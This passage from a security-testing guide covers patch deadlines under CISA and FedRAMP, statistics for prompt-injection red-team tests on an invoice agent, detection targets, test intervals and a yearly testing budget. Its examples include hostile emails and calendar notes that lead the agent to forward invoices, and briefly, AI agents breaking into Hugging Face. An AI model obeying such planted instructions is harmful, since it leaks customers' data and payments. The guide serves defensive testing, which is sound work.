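| Three or four | 3 days, plus a forensic check if the flaw is in the catalogue and gives total control |
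| Two | 14 days, or 60 if the two are automation and total control |
| One | 14 days if the flaw is in the catalogue; 60 days for exposure or automation; the next major upgrade for total control |
| None | The next major upgrade |

Any three of the four conditions are enough to put a flaw in the directive's three-day tier, although news reports often illustrate the tier with a flaw that meets all four. For example, if one of October's worst Langflow flaws is on a server open to the internet, an attacker can automate the exploit, and it gives full control, the deadline is three days even if nobody has yet used the flaw in an attack. If the operator takes the server off the internet, the deadline becomes 60 days. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* points out that the deadlines change with the facts, so this is a legitimate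 way to gain time. If CISA then adds the flaw to its catalogue, the deadline returns to three days, with a forensic check, even if the server is still off the internet.

The forensic check is needed because a patch doesn't remove an attacker who has already got in. In CISA's guidance, as Inside Privacy summarises it, investigators first save data that would be lost if the machine were switched off. They collect the evidence they need and then apply critical patches, all within 24 hours of the flaw's entry in the catalogue, and they report within 72 hours. On an agent platform, they should also save the agents' memory and records of tool calls, because a patch won't remove an instruction that an attacker planted in an agent's notes.

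The case for such short deadlines is that organisations were patching too slowly. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* cites a Verizon report that found organisations fully fixed only 26% of the catalogue's flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix was 43 days. CISA expects agencies to make time by postponing other work. At one large agency it analysed, 1% of vulnerabilities fell into the three-day tier and 60% could wait for the next upgrade.

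Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's catalogue, expects three-day deadlines to be more frequent than that suggests, and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". It also criticizes the guidance for not addressing flaws that have no patch, or flaws that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. The first gap is serious for agent platforms because no patch makes a language model reliably ignore planted instructions.

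### FedRAMP's deadlines

CISA's directive applies to federal agencies. Their cloud suppliers follow rules set by FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal use. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) sets deadlines according to how much harm a flaw could do to agencies, whether an attacker could probably exploit it, and whether an attack could come from the internet. Suppliers rate the harm themselves on the scale in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026), which runs from N1, a minimal effect, to N5, a debilitating effect on more than one agency.

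Certifications come in four classes, from A to D, with D giving the most assurance. These are the deadlines for Class C:

| Potential harm | Likely exploitable, reachable from the internet | Likely exploitable, not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5: debilitating for several agencies | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4: debilitating for one, or disruptive for several | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
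| N3: disruptive for one agency | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2: narrow effect | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

The scheme's deadlines range from 12 hours, for the worst kind of flaw in a Class D service, to 192 days.

These deadlines are less strict than they look, because they run from when the supplier has evaluated the flaw. A Class C supplier has five days from detection to do that, so its two-day deadline can fall seven days after detection. A Class D supplier has two days to evaluate the flaw before its 12 hours begin. A supplier can also meet a deadline with a partial fix that lowers the harm rating. The rules say suppliers "should" meet the deadlines but "must" track and report their vulnerabilities. A supplier that misses a deadline has to report the flaw as overdue and explain why. A flaw that will remain beyond 192 days goes on a list of accepted vulnerabilities, again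 with an explanation.

The rules become mandatory on December 7, 2026, the same day federal agencies must begin meeting CISA's deadlines. In a June notice, FedRAMP (2026) said it had moved the date up from June 2027 because of CISA's directive. Until March 7, 2027, a supplier that isn't ready can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which agencies will hear about. After that, FedRAMP will revoke the certification. In November, FedRAMP announced that it would collect information on suppliers' progress.

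Some suppliers say they lack the resources to fix exploitable flaws within days. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, replied that such companies should not be allowed to sell to federal agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He was speaking after July's break-in at Hugging Face, in which AI agents used previously unknown flaws. A deadline for fixing known flaws would not have directly stopped those attacks, but a supplier that can repair its systems in two days will also recover faster from attacks that use unknown flaws.

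Suppliers who rate their own flaws have an incentive to rate them too low. FedRAMP has several safeguards against this. Suppliers must assume that an attacker can automate an attack unless they have evidence otherwise, and their reports must give a flaw's earlier harm ratings as well as its current one. If they don't know how bad the effect would be, FedRAMP (2026) tells them in its definitions to treat it as debilitating. Reckless or deliberate underrating will count against their certification. FedRAMP seems to expect bad ratings to come to light when someone exploits the flaw, which may be too late to protect the agencies' data on the platform. Other buyers could adopt the rule about earlier ratings and have an outsider re-rate a sample of flaws every few months.

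### One flaw under both schemes

Suppose several federal agencies rent the clerk's invoice agent from its supplier, which has a Class C certification, and the supplier discovers the attachment flaw. The mail connector is on a private network, and its one token opens every customer's mailbox.

| Scheme | Question | Answer | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| BOD 26-04 | In the KEV catalogue? | No, the flaw is in the supplier's own code and has no CVE | |
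| | Publicly exposed? | No, the connector accepts no connections from the internet | |
| | Automatable? | Yes, a script can send the emails | |
| | Total control? | No, the attacker reads only files that the connector's account can open | 60 days |
| FedRAMP | Likely exploitable? | Yes, any stranger can send an invoice | |
| | Reachable from the internet? | Yes, the hidden instruction arrives from there | |
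| | Potential harm? | N5, because the token exposes most of the data of several agencies | 2 days after evaluation |

The two schemes apply to different organisations, so the supplier wouldn't have to choose between them. But a private company that wanted to borrow one would get very different results depending on which it picked. Part of the gap comes from how they define exposure. CISA counts a system as exposed if strangers can reach it. FedRAMP counts any system that might act on something sent from the internet, even if the system has no direct connection to it. Its example is a database behind a firewall, which an attacker reaches by typing a database command into a public web form. Prompt injection works in the same way, so FedRAMP's definition suits agent platforms better. The rest of the gap comes from the harm rating, which takes account of what the token gives access to.

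The answers to CISA's questions are also open to argument, so the deadline depends on who gives them. Someone who counts email as public access would answer "yes" twice and get a deadline of 14 days. Another person might argue that no attacker can *reliably* automate the attack because the model often refuses. They would give no "yes" answers and could wait for the next upgrade.

The supplier might try to gain time under FedRAMP's rules by giving each customer a separate token. That could justify an N4 rating and a four-day deadline, although an attacker could simply email each agency in turn. The supplier might also install a filter for hostile invoices, because FedRAMP no longer counts a flaw as reachable from the internet once something blocks the attack before it arrives. That rule is sensible for attacks with a recognisable form. A filter for hidden instructions is much less dependable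 because an attacker can reword them, so an operator shouldn't extend a deadline because of one. In this case the proper repair is a few lines of code, so there would be little reason to extend it anyway.

### Behaviour that varies between runs

A deadline works for the attachment flaw because the flaw is either present or fixed. It works less well for an agent's tendency to obey planted instructions, which may appear in one run and not the next. A criterion for such behaviour needs to specify a rate and a number of attempts.

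The formula for repeated runs in the section on penetration testing can also be used to set an upper limit on an attack's success rate when every attempt fails. Suppose testers make 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If the true success rate were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, and at higher rates this would happen less often. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no more than about 1%. This limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of attempts.

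A 1% success rate is still a risk because an attacker can send more than one email. With 100 tries at 1% each, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The next table gives the same calculation for tests of different sizes, all with no successes.

| Failed attempts in the test | Highest true rate (95% confidence) | Attacker's chance with 100 tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | Over 99.9% |
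| 100 | 3.0% | 95% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

These are worst cases, and the true rate may be much lower. But even if twenty attacks all fail, which might look like a thorough test in a report, the agent could still obey one hostile email in eight.

The same arithmetic applies to retests. Suppose an attack worked 10% of the time before a fix and fails 20 times in a row after it. This is weak evidence that the fix works, because the unrepaired agent would produce the same result 12% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes 29 failures in a row, or 299 for an attack that worked 1% of the time.

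All this assumes that the testers recognise every successful attack. If their method misses half of them, 300 apparent failures put the limit at 2% instead of 1%. Testers who read only the agent's final reply, a mistake described under red-team exercises, could miss nearly all successful attacks, and running more attempts would not make up for that.

The attempts also have to cover each combination of harmful goal and entry point. Ten goals and four entry points, at 300 attempts per combination, come to 12,000 runs. Most companies will want to use large samples only for the few goals that would do the most damage, and about 30 attempts for the rest.

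For some goals, even 3,000 attempts wouldn't be enough. If a single false payment could ruin the company, a success criterion of 0.1% is the wrong kind. A better approach is to have the ledger connector reject any payment to a new account until a person has approved it, and then to test the connector. The tester can bypass the model and send forbidden payments directly to the connector, which must reject every one. The agent may still obey a planted instruction sometimes, but the connector will block the payment.

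### Attackers who learn

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the chances of the next. That is reasonable when a tester sends a fixed set of prompts to an agent that starts afresh each time. But real attackers read the reply, work out why the attempt failed and change the next one, so their chances may improve with each attempt.

Test attempts can also be less varied than they look. If 300 prompts are small variations on one sentence that the agent has learned to reject, all 300 will fail for the same reason and in effect count as one attempt.

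An average attack success rate can hide an attack that works every time. Suppose two agents both have a rate of 1%. The first has a 1% chance of obeying any hostile email, whatever the wording. The second rejects 99 wordings out of 100 but always obeys the remaining one. An attacker who tries 100 random wordings has about the same chance of breaking either agent. But after one success against the second agent, the attacker can reuse that wording against every customer of the platform, and it will always work. Testers can distinguish the two cases by repeating any successful attack a few dozen times, word for word.

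A criterion for agent behaviour should have two parts. The first is the success rate of a large, varied set of attacks that the testers fix in advance, which is useful for comparing versions of the agent. The second is a time limit for an attacker who adapts, such as five working days per goal with a copy of the agent and its tool descriptions. Testers should report how long the attacker took to succeed, or that the time ran out. A result such as "no success in five days by two people who had broken similar agents" is closer to what an operator needs to know than "0 out of 300", although nobody can attach a confidence level to it because it depends on the attacker's skill.

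### Detection within 24 hours

A common-sense criterion for red-team exercises against the defenders is that staff should detect the attack within 24 hours. Two people could easily disagree about whether a company has met this criterion, even though it sets a specific time limit.

The first disagreement is about when to start the clock. Time to detect runs from the attacker's first action, so the company in the poisoned-document scenario took 26 hours and would have failed. It would have passed if the count had started when the file left, just under 21 hours before detection. Starting at the first alert would be even more lenient, because it would leave out any delay before the alert.

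A hostile email can sit unopened for three days, leaving little to detect until the clerk asks the agent to read it. An instruction in an agent's memory could wait even longer. It is therefore fairer to record two detection times, one measured from the attacker's first action and one from the agent's first unauthorised tool call. The company should choose which of them the 24 hours refers to before the exercise begins.

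The clock should stop when a person on the defending side recognises that an attack is under way. Unread alerts shouldn't count, and neither should warnings from the red team or other outsiders. If unread alerts counted, the government organisation in CISA's exercise might have passed. Automatic responses are harder to classify. If software cancels the mail connector's token within seconds, that limits the damage, and the report should give that time separately. But somebody still has to realise what happened, or the attacker can return by another route.

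A criterion that covers several exercises should use the share of *all* attacks that staff detected within 24 hours, because a median detection time can hide missed attacks. Suppose staff detect three attacks after one, two and five hours, and miss two others completely. The median of the three detection times is two hours, and counting the misses as longer than any of the others raises it only to five hours. Both medians are well under 24 hours, but staff detected only three of the five attacks.

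If staff detect five attacks out of five, their true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, because at that rate they would detect all five about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). To show with the same 95% confidence that the rate is at least 80%, they would need 14 detections in a row, and for 90% they would need 29. Running 29 red-team exercises of 12 weeks each is impractical, but a company could run 29 small drills, such as having an authorised person open a canary file at an unannounced time. The drills should vary in hour, day and method, because 29 alerts that all go to the same careful analyst on weekday mornings are not independent evidence of how well staff detect attacks on a Saturday night. The drills also test only the response to the first alert, so they supplement the full exercise rather than replace it.

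A 24-hour limit for detecting attacks is long compared with the speed of real attackers. The *2026 Global Threat Report* from the security company CrowdStrike puts the average breakout time, which is how long attackers take to move from the first machine they control to another, at 29 minutes for criminal intrusions in 2025. A hijacked agent may not need to move, because it already has the credentials. A company that detects every attack in 23 hours may therefore meet its criterion and still lose its data each time.

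Even so, a 24-hour detection target is worth keeping as a minimum, because many organisations do far worse. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, reports in *M-Trends 2026* that attackers went undetected for a median of 14 days in the intrusions it investigated in 2025. That figure understates the problem because it excludes intrusions that nobody discovered. Detection after a day won't bring back the first file, but it can stop the agent from sending it again and limit how many other sessions open the same document. A company without a night shift can realistically meet the target on most days, which matters because staff tend to ignore a target they always miss.

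A 24-hour limit is too loose for a company that already responds faster. The water company in CISA's exercise responded within minutes, so it couldn't have used that limit to see whether it was getting better or worse. For actions that can't be undone, such as payments and outgoing files, no human team will be quick enough, so the criterion should be that the platform holds the action until someone approves it, or cancels the token automatically when a canary file is opened.

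### A criterion for each test

Whoever sets the criteria should write them down before the test, along with who assigns severities and what happens after a failure. If failing a criterion has no consequence, such as a delayed launch or a disabled connector, people will soon treat it as a formality. Each exception needs a named owner and an expiry date.

The criteria below are suggestions for the invoice agent's supplier, and the numbers are judgements that another company might reasonably change. Any of the criteria can be met dishonestly or carelessly, so the last column gives a way to check each one.

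| Test | Suggested criterion | How someone could game it | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security code review | Reviewers have traced outside content to every tool that can run commands, open files, send messages or spend money. Each confirmed flaw has a fix and a test that fails on the old code. | Leave a connector off the list, or never try to confirm the awkward findings | Compare the list with the tools the live agent receives, and count the findings still unconfirmed |
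| Vulnerability scanning | The scanner reached every system in the inventory, and no flaw is past its deadline. | Remove systems from the inventory, underrate flaws, or close a finding and reopen it to restart the clock | Compare the inventory with cloud bills, and date each flaw from its first detection |
| Penetration test | With the source code and one customer's login, two experienced testers could not reach another customer's canary in ten working days. Every attack they did demonstrate fails on retest, including reworded versions. | Exclude the weakest endpoints, hire inexperienced testers, or test a copy with stricter settings than the live platform | Ask for the endpoints tried, the hours spent and a comparison of the two sets of settings |
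| Red-team exercise on agent behaviour | For each of the most harmful goals, none of 300 varied attacks succeeds, and neither does an adaptive attacker in five days. The agent still completes at least 90% of its ordinary tasks. | Use 300 versions of one weak prompt, or choose attacks that need tools the agent lacks | Read a random sample of the attacks, and have the agent do something harmless with the same tools |
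| Red-team exercise on defenders | Staff recognise every attack within 24 hours of the attacker's first action and cancel the stolen tokens. Missed attacks count as failures. | Warn the staff, choose a noisy attack, or start it when the best analyst is on duty | Let the control team choose the time in secret, and compare the red team's log with the defenders' |

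## How often to run each test

A security test describes the platform as it was on the day of the test. The result goes out of date when someone changes the platform or when attackers learn something new about software that hasn't changed. Rules and guidance therefore set a maximum time between tests, require a new test after certain changes, or both.

### Required and recommended intervals

The European Union's Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 requires banks and other financial firms to scan the systems behind their critical or important functions at least once a week. They must also analyse and test their own software and, where feasible, the source code of suppliers' and open-source software before putting it into use.

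That regulation adds detail to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, which sets longer intervals for broader tests. Article 24 (Springlex's copy) requires appropriate tests of the same important systems every year. Article 26 (reproduced in Advisera's *DORA Chapter 4 Article 26*) requires firms selected by the authorities to run threat-led tests at least every three years, though an authority can ask a firm to test more or less often.

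PCI DSS requires companies that handle payment cards to run internal and external vulnerability scans every three months, according to the rules reproduced in WithPCI's *11.3.1 Internal vulnerability scans are performed* and *11.3.2 External vulnerability scans are performed*. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"* that scans should be no more than 90 days apart, and that a company must also scan after every significant change. The vendor Edgescan describes scans after a change as only encouraged, so vendors' summaries are worth checking against the council's own pages. Penetration tests are due every 12 months and after significant changes, according to the testing firm Blaze Infosec.

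Companies that provide services to others have additional testing requirements. *Monitoring and Testing*, a compliance guide, says they must test the barriers between network segments every six months. Kroll's *The Impact of PCI DSS 4.0 on Organizational Penetration Testing Strategies* says they must also confirm by penetration test that customers' environments are separate, a requirement that was optional until March 31, 2025. The test with two invented customers, described under penetration testing, is one way to do this.

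FedRAMP sets different testing intervals for its four classes of certification, and most of them are recommended rather than required. The compulsory checks differ between its two certification routes, Rev5 and the newer 20x. Microsoft's *Establish Recurring AI Red Teaming Validation Cadence* is advice for anyone who runs agents.

| Source | Whom it covers | Test | Longest interval | Duty or advice |
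|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | EU financial firms | Scan of systems behind critical or important functions | 1 week | Duty |
| Delegated Regulation 2024/1774 | EU financial firms | Source code review | Before deployment | Duty |
| DORA, Article 24 | EU financial firms, except the smallest | Appropriate tests of the same systems | 1 year | Duty |
| DORA, Article 26 | EU financial firms the authorities select | Threat-led test | 3 years, unless the authority changes it | Duty |
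| PCI DSS | Companies that handle payment cards | Internal and external scans | 3 months, and after significant changes | Duty |
| PCI DSS | The same | Penetration test | 12 months, and after significant changes | Duty |
| PCI DSS | Service providers | Test of network barriers | 6 months | Duty |
| FedRAMP | US federal cloud suppliers | Detection on systems likely to drift from their intended settings | Class A 3 months, B 1 month, C 14 days, D 7 days | Advice |
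| FedRAMP | The same | Detection on all other systems | A and B 6 months, C and D 1 month | Advice |
| FedRAMP | The same | Detection on samples of similar machines | A 14 days, B 7 days, C 3 days, D 1 day | Advice |
| FedRAMP | The same | Check that machines are in their intended state | 20x: B 7 days, C 3 days. Rev5: C and D 1 month | Duty |
| Microsoft | Anyone who runs agents | Repeat red-team test of an agent | 3 months if high-risk, 6 months if lower-risk | Advice |

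Only the last row is specifically about agents, and it isn't binding. FedRAMP comes closest to requiring agent testing, because its suppliers must look for every kind of weakness, not only CVEs, and obeying planted instructions is surely a weakness.

FedRAMP also requires suppliers to treat a failure in their detection process as a vulnerability. If a scanner can't log in, for example, the supplier has to evaluate and fix the problem like any other vulnerability. In its June notice, FedRAMP (2026) called the monthly scans that most Rev5 suppliers were running "insufficient".

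Some of these duties indirectly affect companies that the rules don't name. A bank that uses the clerk's invoice agent must check whether the agent's supplier handles vulnerabilities and reports at least the critical ones. The bank's contract may therefore require the supplier to run weekly scans, even though no regulator does.

### Testing after a change

AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP03 Implement continuous security validation with automated remediation* argues that testing quarterly when code changes weekly leaves most of an application untested most of the time. AWS sells such testing, and the page recommends its product, AWS Security Agent.

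The argument is too strong for ordinary code. If each weekly release rewrites 2% of a platform's code, at most 26% of the code is new by the next quarterly test, so the last result still covers most of it. The argument applies much better to an agent's behaviour, because one new sentence in a system prompt can alter the response to every request, and a new model can do so without any change to the platform's code.

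A company therefore needs to decide which changes trigger a test, regardless of how many lines they alter. Blaze Infosec's examples of a significant change under PCI DSS include a new payment application, a major release and a new payment API. AWS lists edited prompts, new tools, wider permissions and new ways for agents to work together as triggers, and Microsoft adds model upgrades. An edit to a system prompt might look trivial by the standard of the PCI DSS examples. The table lists suggested tests for such changes.

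| Change | What to test before release | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | The full set of agent attacks, plus ordinary tasks | The new model may obey wording that the old one rejected |
| New connector or skill | Code review, dependency scan, and attacks that combine the new tool with existing ones | A harmless tool can complete a harmful sequence |
| Wider permission | The permission check in the code, and attacks that could use the new access | An old medium-severity finding may now do critical damage |
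| Edited system prompt | A short set of agent attacks, plus ordinary tasks | The edit may weaken an unrelated instruction |
| New hand-off between agents | Planted instructions in the messages they exchange | One agent may trust what another passes on |
| Changed description of a remote tool | A comparison with the saved copy, then a review | The tool's owner can change it without telling anyone |

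New connectors deserve more testing than their size suggests. On a platform with 18 connectors, a nineteenth creates 36 new two-step sequences, because it can come before or after each of the others. Most will be harmless, but Zha and colleagues found their 19 harmful chains in combinations like these.

A change to a remote tool is the easiest to miss because it can happen without the company releasing anything. The company's software should save each tool description and withhold any new version from the agent until someone has read it. Hosted models can also change without a release by the company, but where the provider offers a fixed version, the company can use it and decide when to switch to a new one.

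EU financial firms must have procedures that check security requirements for every change to software, hardware, systems or security parameters, and whoever approves a change must be independent of whoever requested it. Editing a system prompt probably counts as such a change, but on many platforms a product manager can edit the prompt in a web page and publish it without anyone else's approval.

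### How long a new flaw stays hidden

Scheduled tests are still necessary, because nobody recognises every risky change. The average time a flaw goes undetected depends on how often the company tests and how good the test is.

Suppose a flaw appears at a random moment and the company tests every *T* days. The next test comes after *T*/2 days on average. If each test independently has a chance *p* of finding the flaw, it takes 1/*p* tests on average to find it. The first comes after *T*/2 days, and each of the other 1/*p* − 1 adds *T* days. The average wait is therefore

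*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2).

A quarterly test with a 50% chance of finding a flaw each time it runs takes about 137 days on average to find it. A weekly test with a 10% chance takes about 67 days, so a much weaker test can find the flaw sooner if it runs often enough.

| Interval | 10% chance per test | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week | 67 days | 11 days | 4 days |
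| Month | 289 days | 46 days | 19 days |
| Quarter | 867 days | 137 days | 56 days |
| Year | 9.5 years | 548 days | 223 days |

These figures leave out the time it takes to write and read a report, which can add weeks to a penetration test.

The formula also shows that doubling a test's chance of success shortens the wait more than running it twice as often. For the quarterly test in the example, testing twice as often cuts the wait from 137 days to 68, while raising the chance from 50% to 100% cuts it to 46. No real test is certain to succeed, but giving penetration testers the source code, or a scanner a working login, raises the chance and is often cheaper than paying for a second round.

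The company can choose how to spread its attempts to attack an agent over time. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the company can make 390 attempts a quarter. If it makes them all at once, at least one will almost certainly succeed, but the average wait between a weakness appearing and a test finding it is about 47 days. If it makes 30 attempts a week, each round has only a 26% chance of success, but the average wait falls to about 23 days. Testing 13 times as often only halves the wait, so a team that would struggle to run weekly rounds can run them monthly with less added delay than it might expect.

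All of this assumes that a test that misses a flaw today might find it next week. That is reasonable for an agent that responds differently each time, and partly true of AI code reviewers, but usually false for a scanner. A scanner with rules for one flaw in ten finds that one at the next scan and keeps missing the other nine until someone changes its rules. The 67-day average is meaningless for those nine because it assumes that each weekly scan has a 10% chance of finding them.

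Running a rule-based scanner more often doesn't help it find a flaw it has no rule for. GitHub published the advisory for the Langflow path traversal flaw, described under vulnerability scanning, 115 days before the public Nuclei rule arrived. During that time, for anyone relying on that rule, hourly scans would have been no better than weekly ones at finding the flaw. Human testers and fixed lists of attack prompts can also have blind spots. Microsoft recommends adding newly developed attacks to each round while keeping the original ones for comparison. For the slower tests, a company can change the testers.

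### Exploitation before the patch

Attackers often don't wait for the next scheduled test. In *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant estimates that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, which means that exploitation came, on average, a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). The figure covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used secretly for months could lower the mean considerably. Exploits were still the most common way in, at 32% of the intrusions Mandiant investigated.

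Rapid7 (2026), a security vendor, counted 146 newly disclosed flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more that attackers had exploited in 2025, up from 71 the year before. That is a tiny fraction of a year's CVEs, so a company can treat such flaws as emergencies if it identifies them quickly.

The emergency fixes to PHP in October 2026 severely tested that ability. About 70% of websites use PHP, a programming language. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, reports that researchers noticed several bugs in 2024 but judged them impossible to exploit, so nobody fixed them. In 2026 a team at the security company Calif, with help from AI, built working attacks. The two flaws, known together as PHP2Shell, let a stranger run code on a server without logging in.

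| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt to exploit the flaws |
| October 20, 21:57 UTC | Decoys run by the security firm OffSeq receive a request shaped like an attack |
| October 21, 14:00 UTC | Scheduled release time for the fixed PHP versions |
| October 21, 16:21 UTC | OffSeq's decoys receive the first of a second kind of attack |
| October 22 | Analysts report large-scale attempts |
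| October 28 | Cybernews reports 24 compromised firewalls and a breach of a US government-linked network |
| November 23 | SecurityWeek reports a new flaw that reopens the same attack path |

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) gives the first date, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) gives the release time. The decoy timings come from *PHP2Shell in the wild* (OffSeq, 2026), though the decoys could not show whether the attempts they recorded would have worked. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports the large-scale attempts.

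A company that scanned quarterly would have waited an average of 45 days after the release for its next scan. With weekly scans, the average wait would have been three and a half days, which was still too long. On October 17, even an hourly scan would have found nothing, because there was no public advisory for scanners to match.

InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending October 21 working out whether they ran PHP, where to get the fixed package and how to tell that it had arrived. A company that keeps an up-to-date list of the packages on every machine can check whether it runs PHP in minutes, without a scan. It can also compare the list with new advisories every day, which takes far less work than a full scan.

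The list has to include equipment that people don't think of as a web server. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) describes attacks on firewalls. A developer asked to list "our PHP servers" might well leave those out. Version numbers can also mislead. OffSeq notes that fixes for three older PHP series came as source-code patches, so a repaired server may still display an old version.

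Mass break-ins did not follow in October. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes the situation late that month, and *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) covers the debate about whether the industry overreacted. The small number of known victims doesn't show whether it did, because fast patching may have kept the number low.

Ferreira (2026) also reports, in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*, that PHP's maintainers knew of the problem long before it became public. Their judgement that it was harmless went out of date as attack tools improved. A company should therefore retest its own "not exploitable" findings with current tools at least once a year. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, describes a related flaw that appeared a month after the fixes, so a server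 that passed its retest in October could need another in November.

### A year on one platform

Suppose the invoice agent's supplier hosts agents for 300 companies. The supplier has 60 servers and containers, 18 connectors and about 30 engineers. It releases new code twice a week, adds a connector every two months and changes its model four times a year. Its testing budget is $200,000, which covers its own staff's time but not the cost of fixing what the tests find.

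The plan below prices staff at $60 an hour, as in earlier sections, and assumes $150 for outside specialists and 20 cents for each automated attack on the agent. The last column is for a year when the budget is halved.

| Test | What the full budget buys | Full budget | Share | Half budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security code review | 600 staff hours, $4,000 of model usage | $40,000 | 20% | $28,000 |
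| Vulnerability scanning | 300 staff hours, $6,000 of tools | $24,000 | 12% | $24,000 |
| Penetration tests | 280 outside hours, 100 staff hours | $48,000 | 24% | $18,000 |
| Red-team exercises on agent behaviour | 120 outside hours, 260 staff hours, $6,400 of model usage | $40,000 | 20% | $18,400 |
| Red-team exercises on defenders | 160 outside hours, 120 staff hours | $31,200 | 16% | $3,600 |
| Reserve for emergencies | 280 staff hours | $16,800 | 8% | $8,000 |

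The staff hours come to 1,660, or roughly one full-time job. If nobody has that time, buying more tools won't help much, because no one will read the reports.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Every proposed code change | An AI reviewer and fixed rules check the code, and a scan checks its dependencies. A person reads changes to connectors, permissions and isolation. |
| Every release that changes a model, prompt, tool or permission | The agent faces 300 automated attacks, 30 for each of the ten most worrying combinations of goal and entry point. |
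| Every day | Software compares the stored package lists with new advisories. |
| Every week | Scanners check all 60 systems, with a login and without one. |
| Every month | An authorised person sets off an alert without warning the security staff. |
| January | Staff audit the whole code base with an AI reviewer and reopen old "not exploitable" findings. |
| February, May, August, November | The agent faces 3,000 automated attacks, and a member of staff spends a week adapting new ones. |
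| March | Two outside testers spend ten working days on the platform. |
| April | They return to attack the repaired flaws. |
| June | An outside specialist spends five days on each of the three most damaging goals. |
| September | Two outside testers spend five days trying to cross from one customer to another. |
| October | An outside team spends two weeks on a secret exercise based on a poisoned document. |

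Running the tests in this order saves some money, because January's audit should remove the flaws that a tool can find before the supplier pays people $150 an hour to look for the rest. October's exercise comes after nine months of drills, by which time the security staff should at least be receiving the alerts.

The quarterly agent tests should coincide with model changes where possible. If the provider withdraws a model at an awkward time, the supplier can run the 3,000 attacks again, because an extra round costs about $600 in usage. Paying someone to read a sample of the results costs more.

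Every repaired flaw gets a retest, whichever test found it. Staff can do most retests by running the new test that came with the fix. The supplier has set aside 40 hours of outside testing to recheck penetration-test findings, because the original tester is more likely than staff to think of a way around the repair.

This calendar would satisfy an EU bank's weekly scanning duty. It would fall short of FedRAMP's recommendations for a Class C supplier, which include checking samples of similar machines every three days. A supplier that handles card payments would have to add quarterly external scans by an approved company. The reserve is for emergencies like the one on October 21. If none occurs, the supplier can use it in December on whatever produced the worst findings that year.

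### Turning slow findings into fast checks

Each flaw that a slow test finds should lead to an automated check that would catch it if it returned, so that the supplier doesn't have to pay the same people to find it again.

| Finding | Slow test that found it | New fast check |
|---|---|---|
| An address on the server answers without a login | Penetration test in March | At every release, software calls each listed address without a login and expects a refusal |
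| One customer's files remain in a container that another customer uses next | Penetration test in September | Every night, a dummy customer leaves a canary string and a second dummy customer looks for it |
| A calendar note makes the agent forward invoices | Specialist in June | The note and 20 rewordings join the automated attacks, and a separate test checks that the mail connector blocks unknown recipients |
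| A connector runs any command that avoids a list of forbidden words | Code audit in January | A fixed rule flags such lists in every proposed change |
| An alert went to someone who had left the company | Exercise in October | Every week, a harmless test alert must get an answer from the person on duty |

By the waiting-time formula, a yearly penetration test with a 50% chance of finding the open address takes 548 days on average to find it, while a check that runs twice a week and always recognises it takes less than two days. This gain applies only if the same flaw comes back, perhaps because a developer copies old code. Finding a different kind of flaw still requires a person with imagination.

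The third example needs both of its checks, because the agent might resist the reworded notes by chance, while the connector's response doesn't vary.

As the supplier adds release checks, developers will adjust the system prompt until the agent passes them, and may teach it to reject those particular attacks and little else. To detect this, the supplier can keep about a fifth of its attacks out of the release checks and use them only in the quarterly rounds. If the agent resists the familiar attacks but obeys the hidden ones, the release checks are no longer a good measure of its security.

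### What to cut if the budget halves

With $100,000, the supplier should first cancel October's outside exercise, which saves $27,600 including staff time. The monthly drills continue for $3,600 and still test whether anyone reacts to an alert. But they would miss a weakness like the water company's, which appeared only after the first alarm.

The next item to cut is the outside specialist in June, along with 60 of the staff hours for agent testing, which saves another $21,600. Staff can continue the quarterly rounds. They will know the platform better than an outsider but will probably repeat their favourite attacks, so two people should take turns.

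Penetration testing drops from 280 outside hours to 100, and its staff time halves, which saves $30,000. The supplier should keep 20 of the outside hours for the retest and spend 80 on a single test of the separation between customers, because a failure there could expose all 300 customers at once. The testers should get the source code on the first day.

Cutting 200 hours of code review saves $12,000. Staff would still read every change to a connector that can send messages, spend money or run commands, but they would leave more of the other code to the AI reviewer. The last $8,800 comes from the reserve.

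Scanning keeps its full $24,000. Halving its staff hours would save only $9,000, and nobody would read the scan reports or trust the inventory on the next October 21. Legal duties also override this order. A supplier bound by PCI DSS can narrow its penetration test only as far as the standard's scope allows, and it can't skip that year's test.
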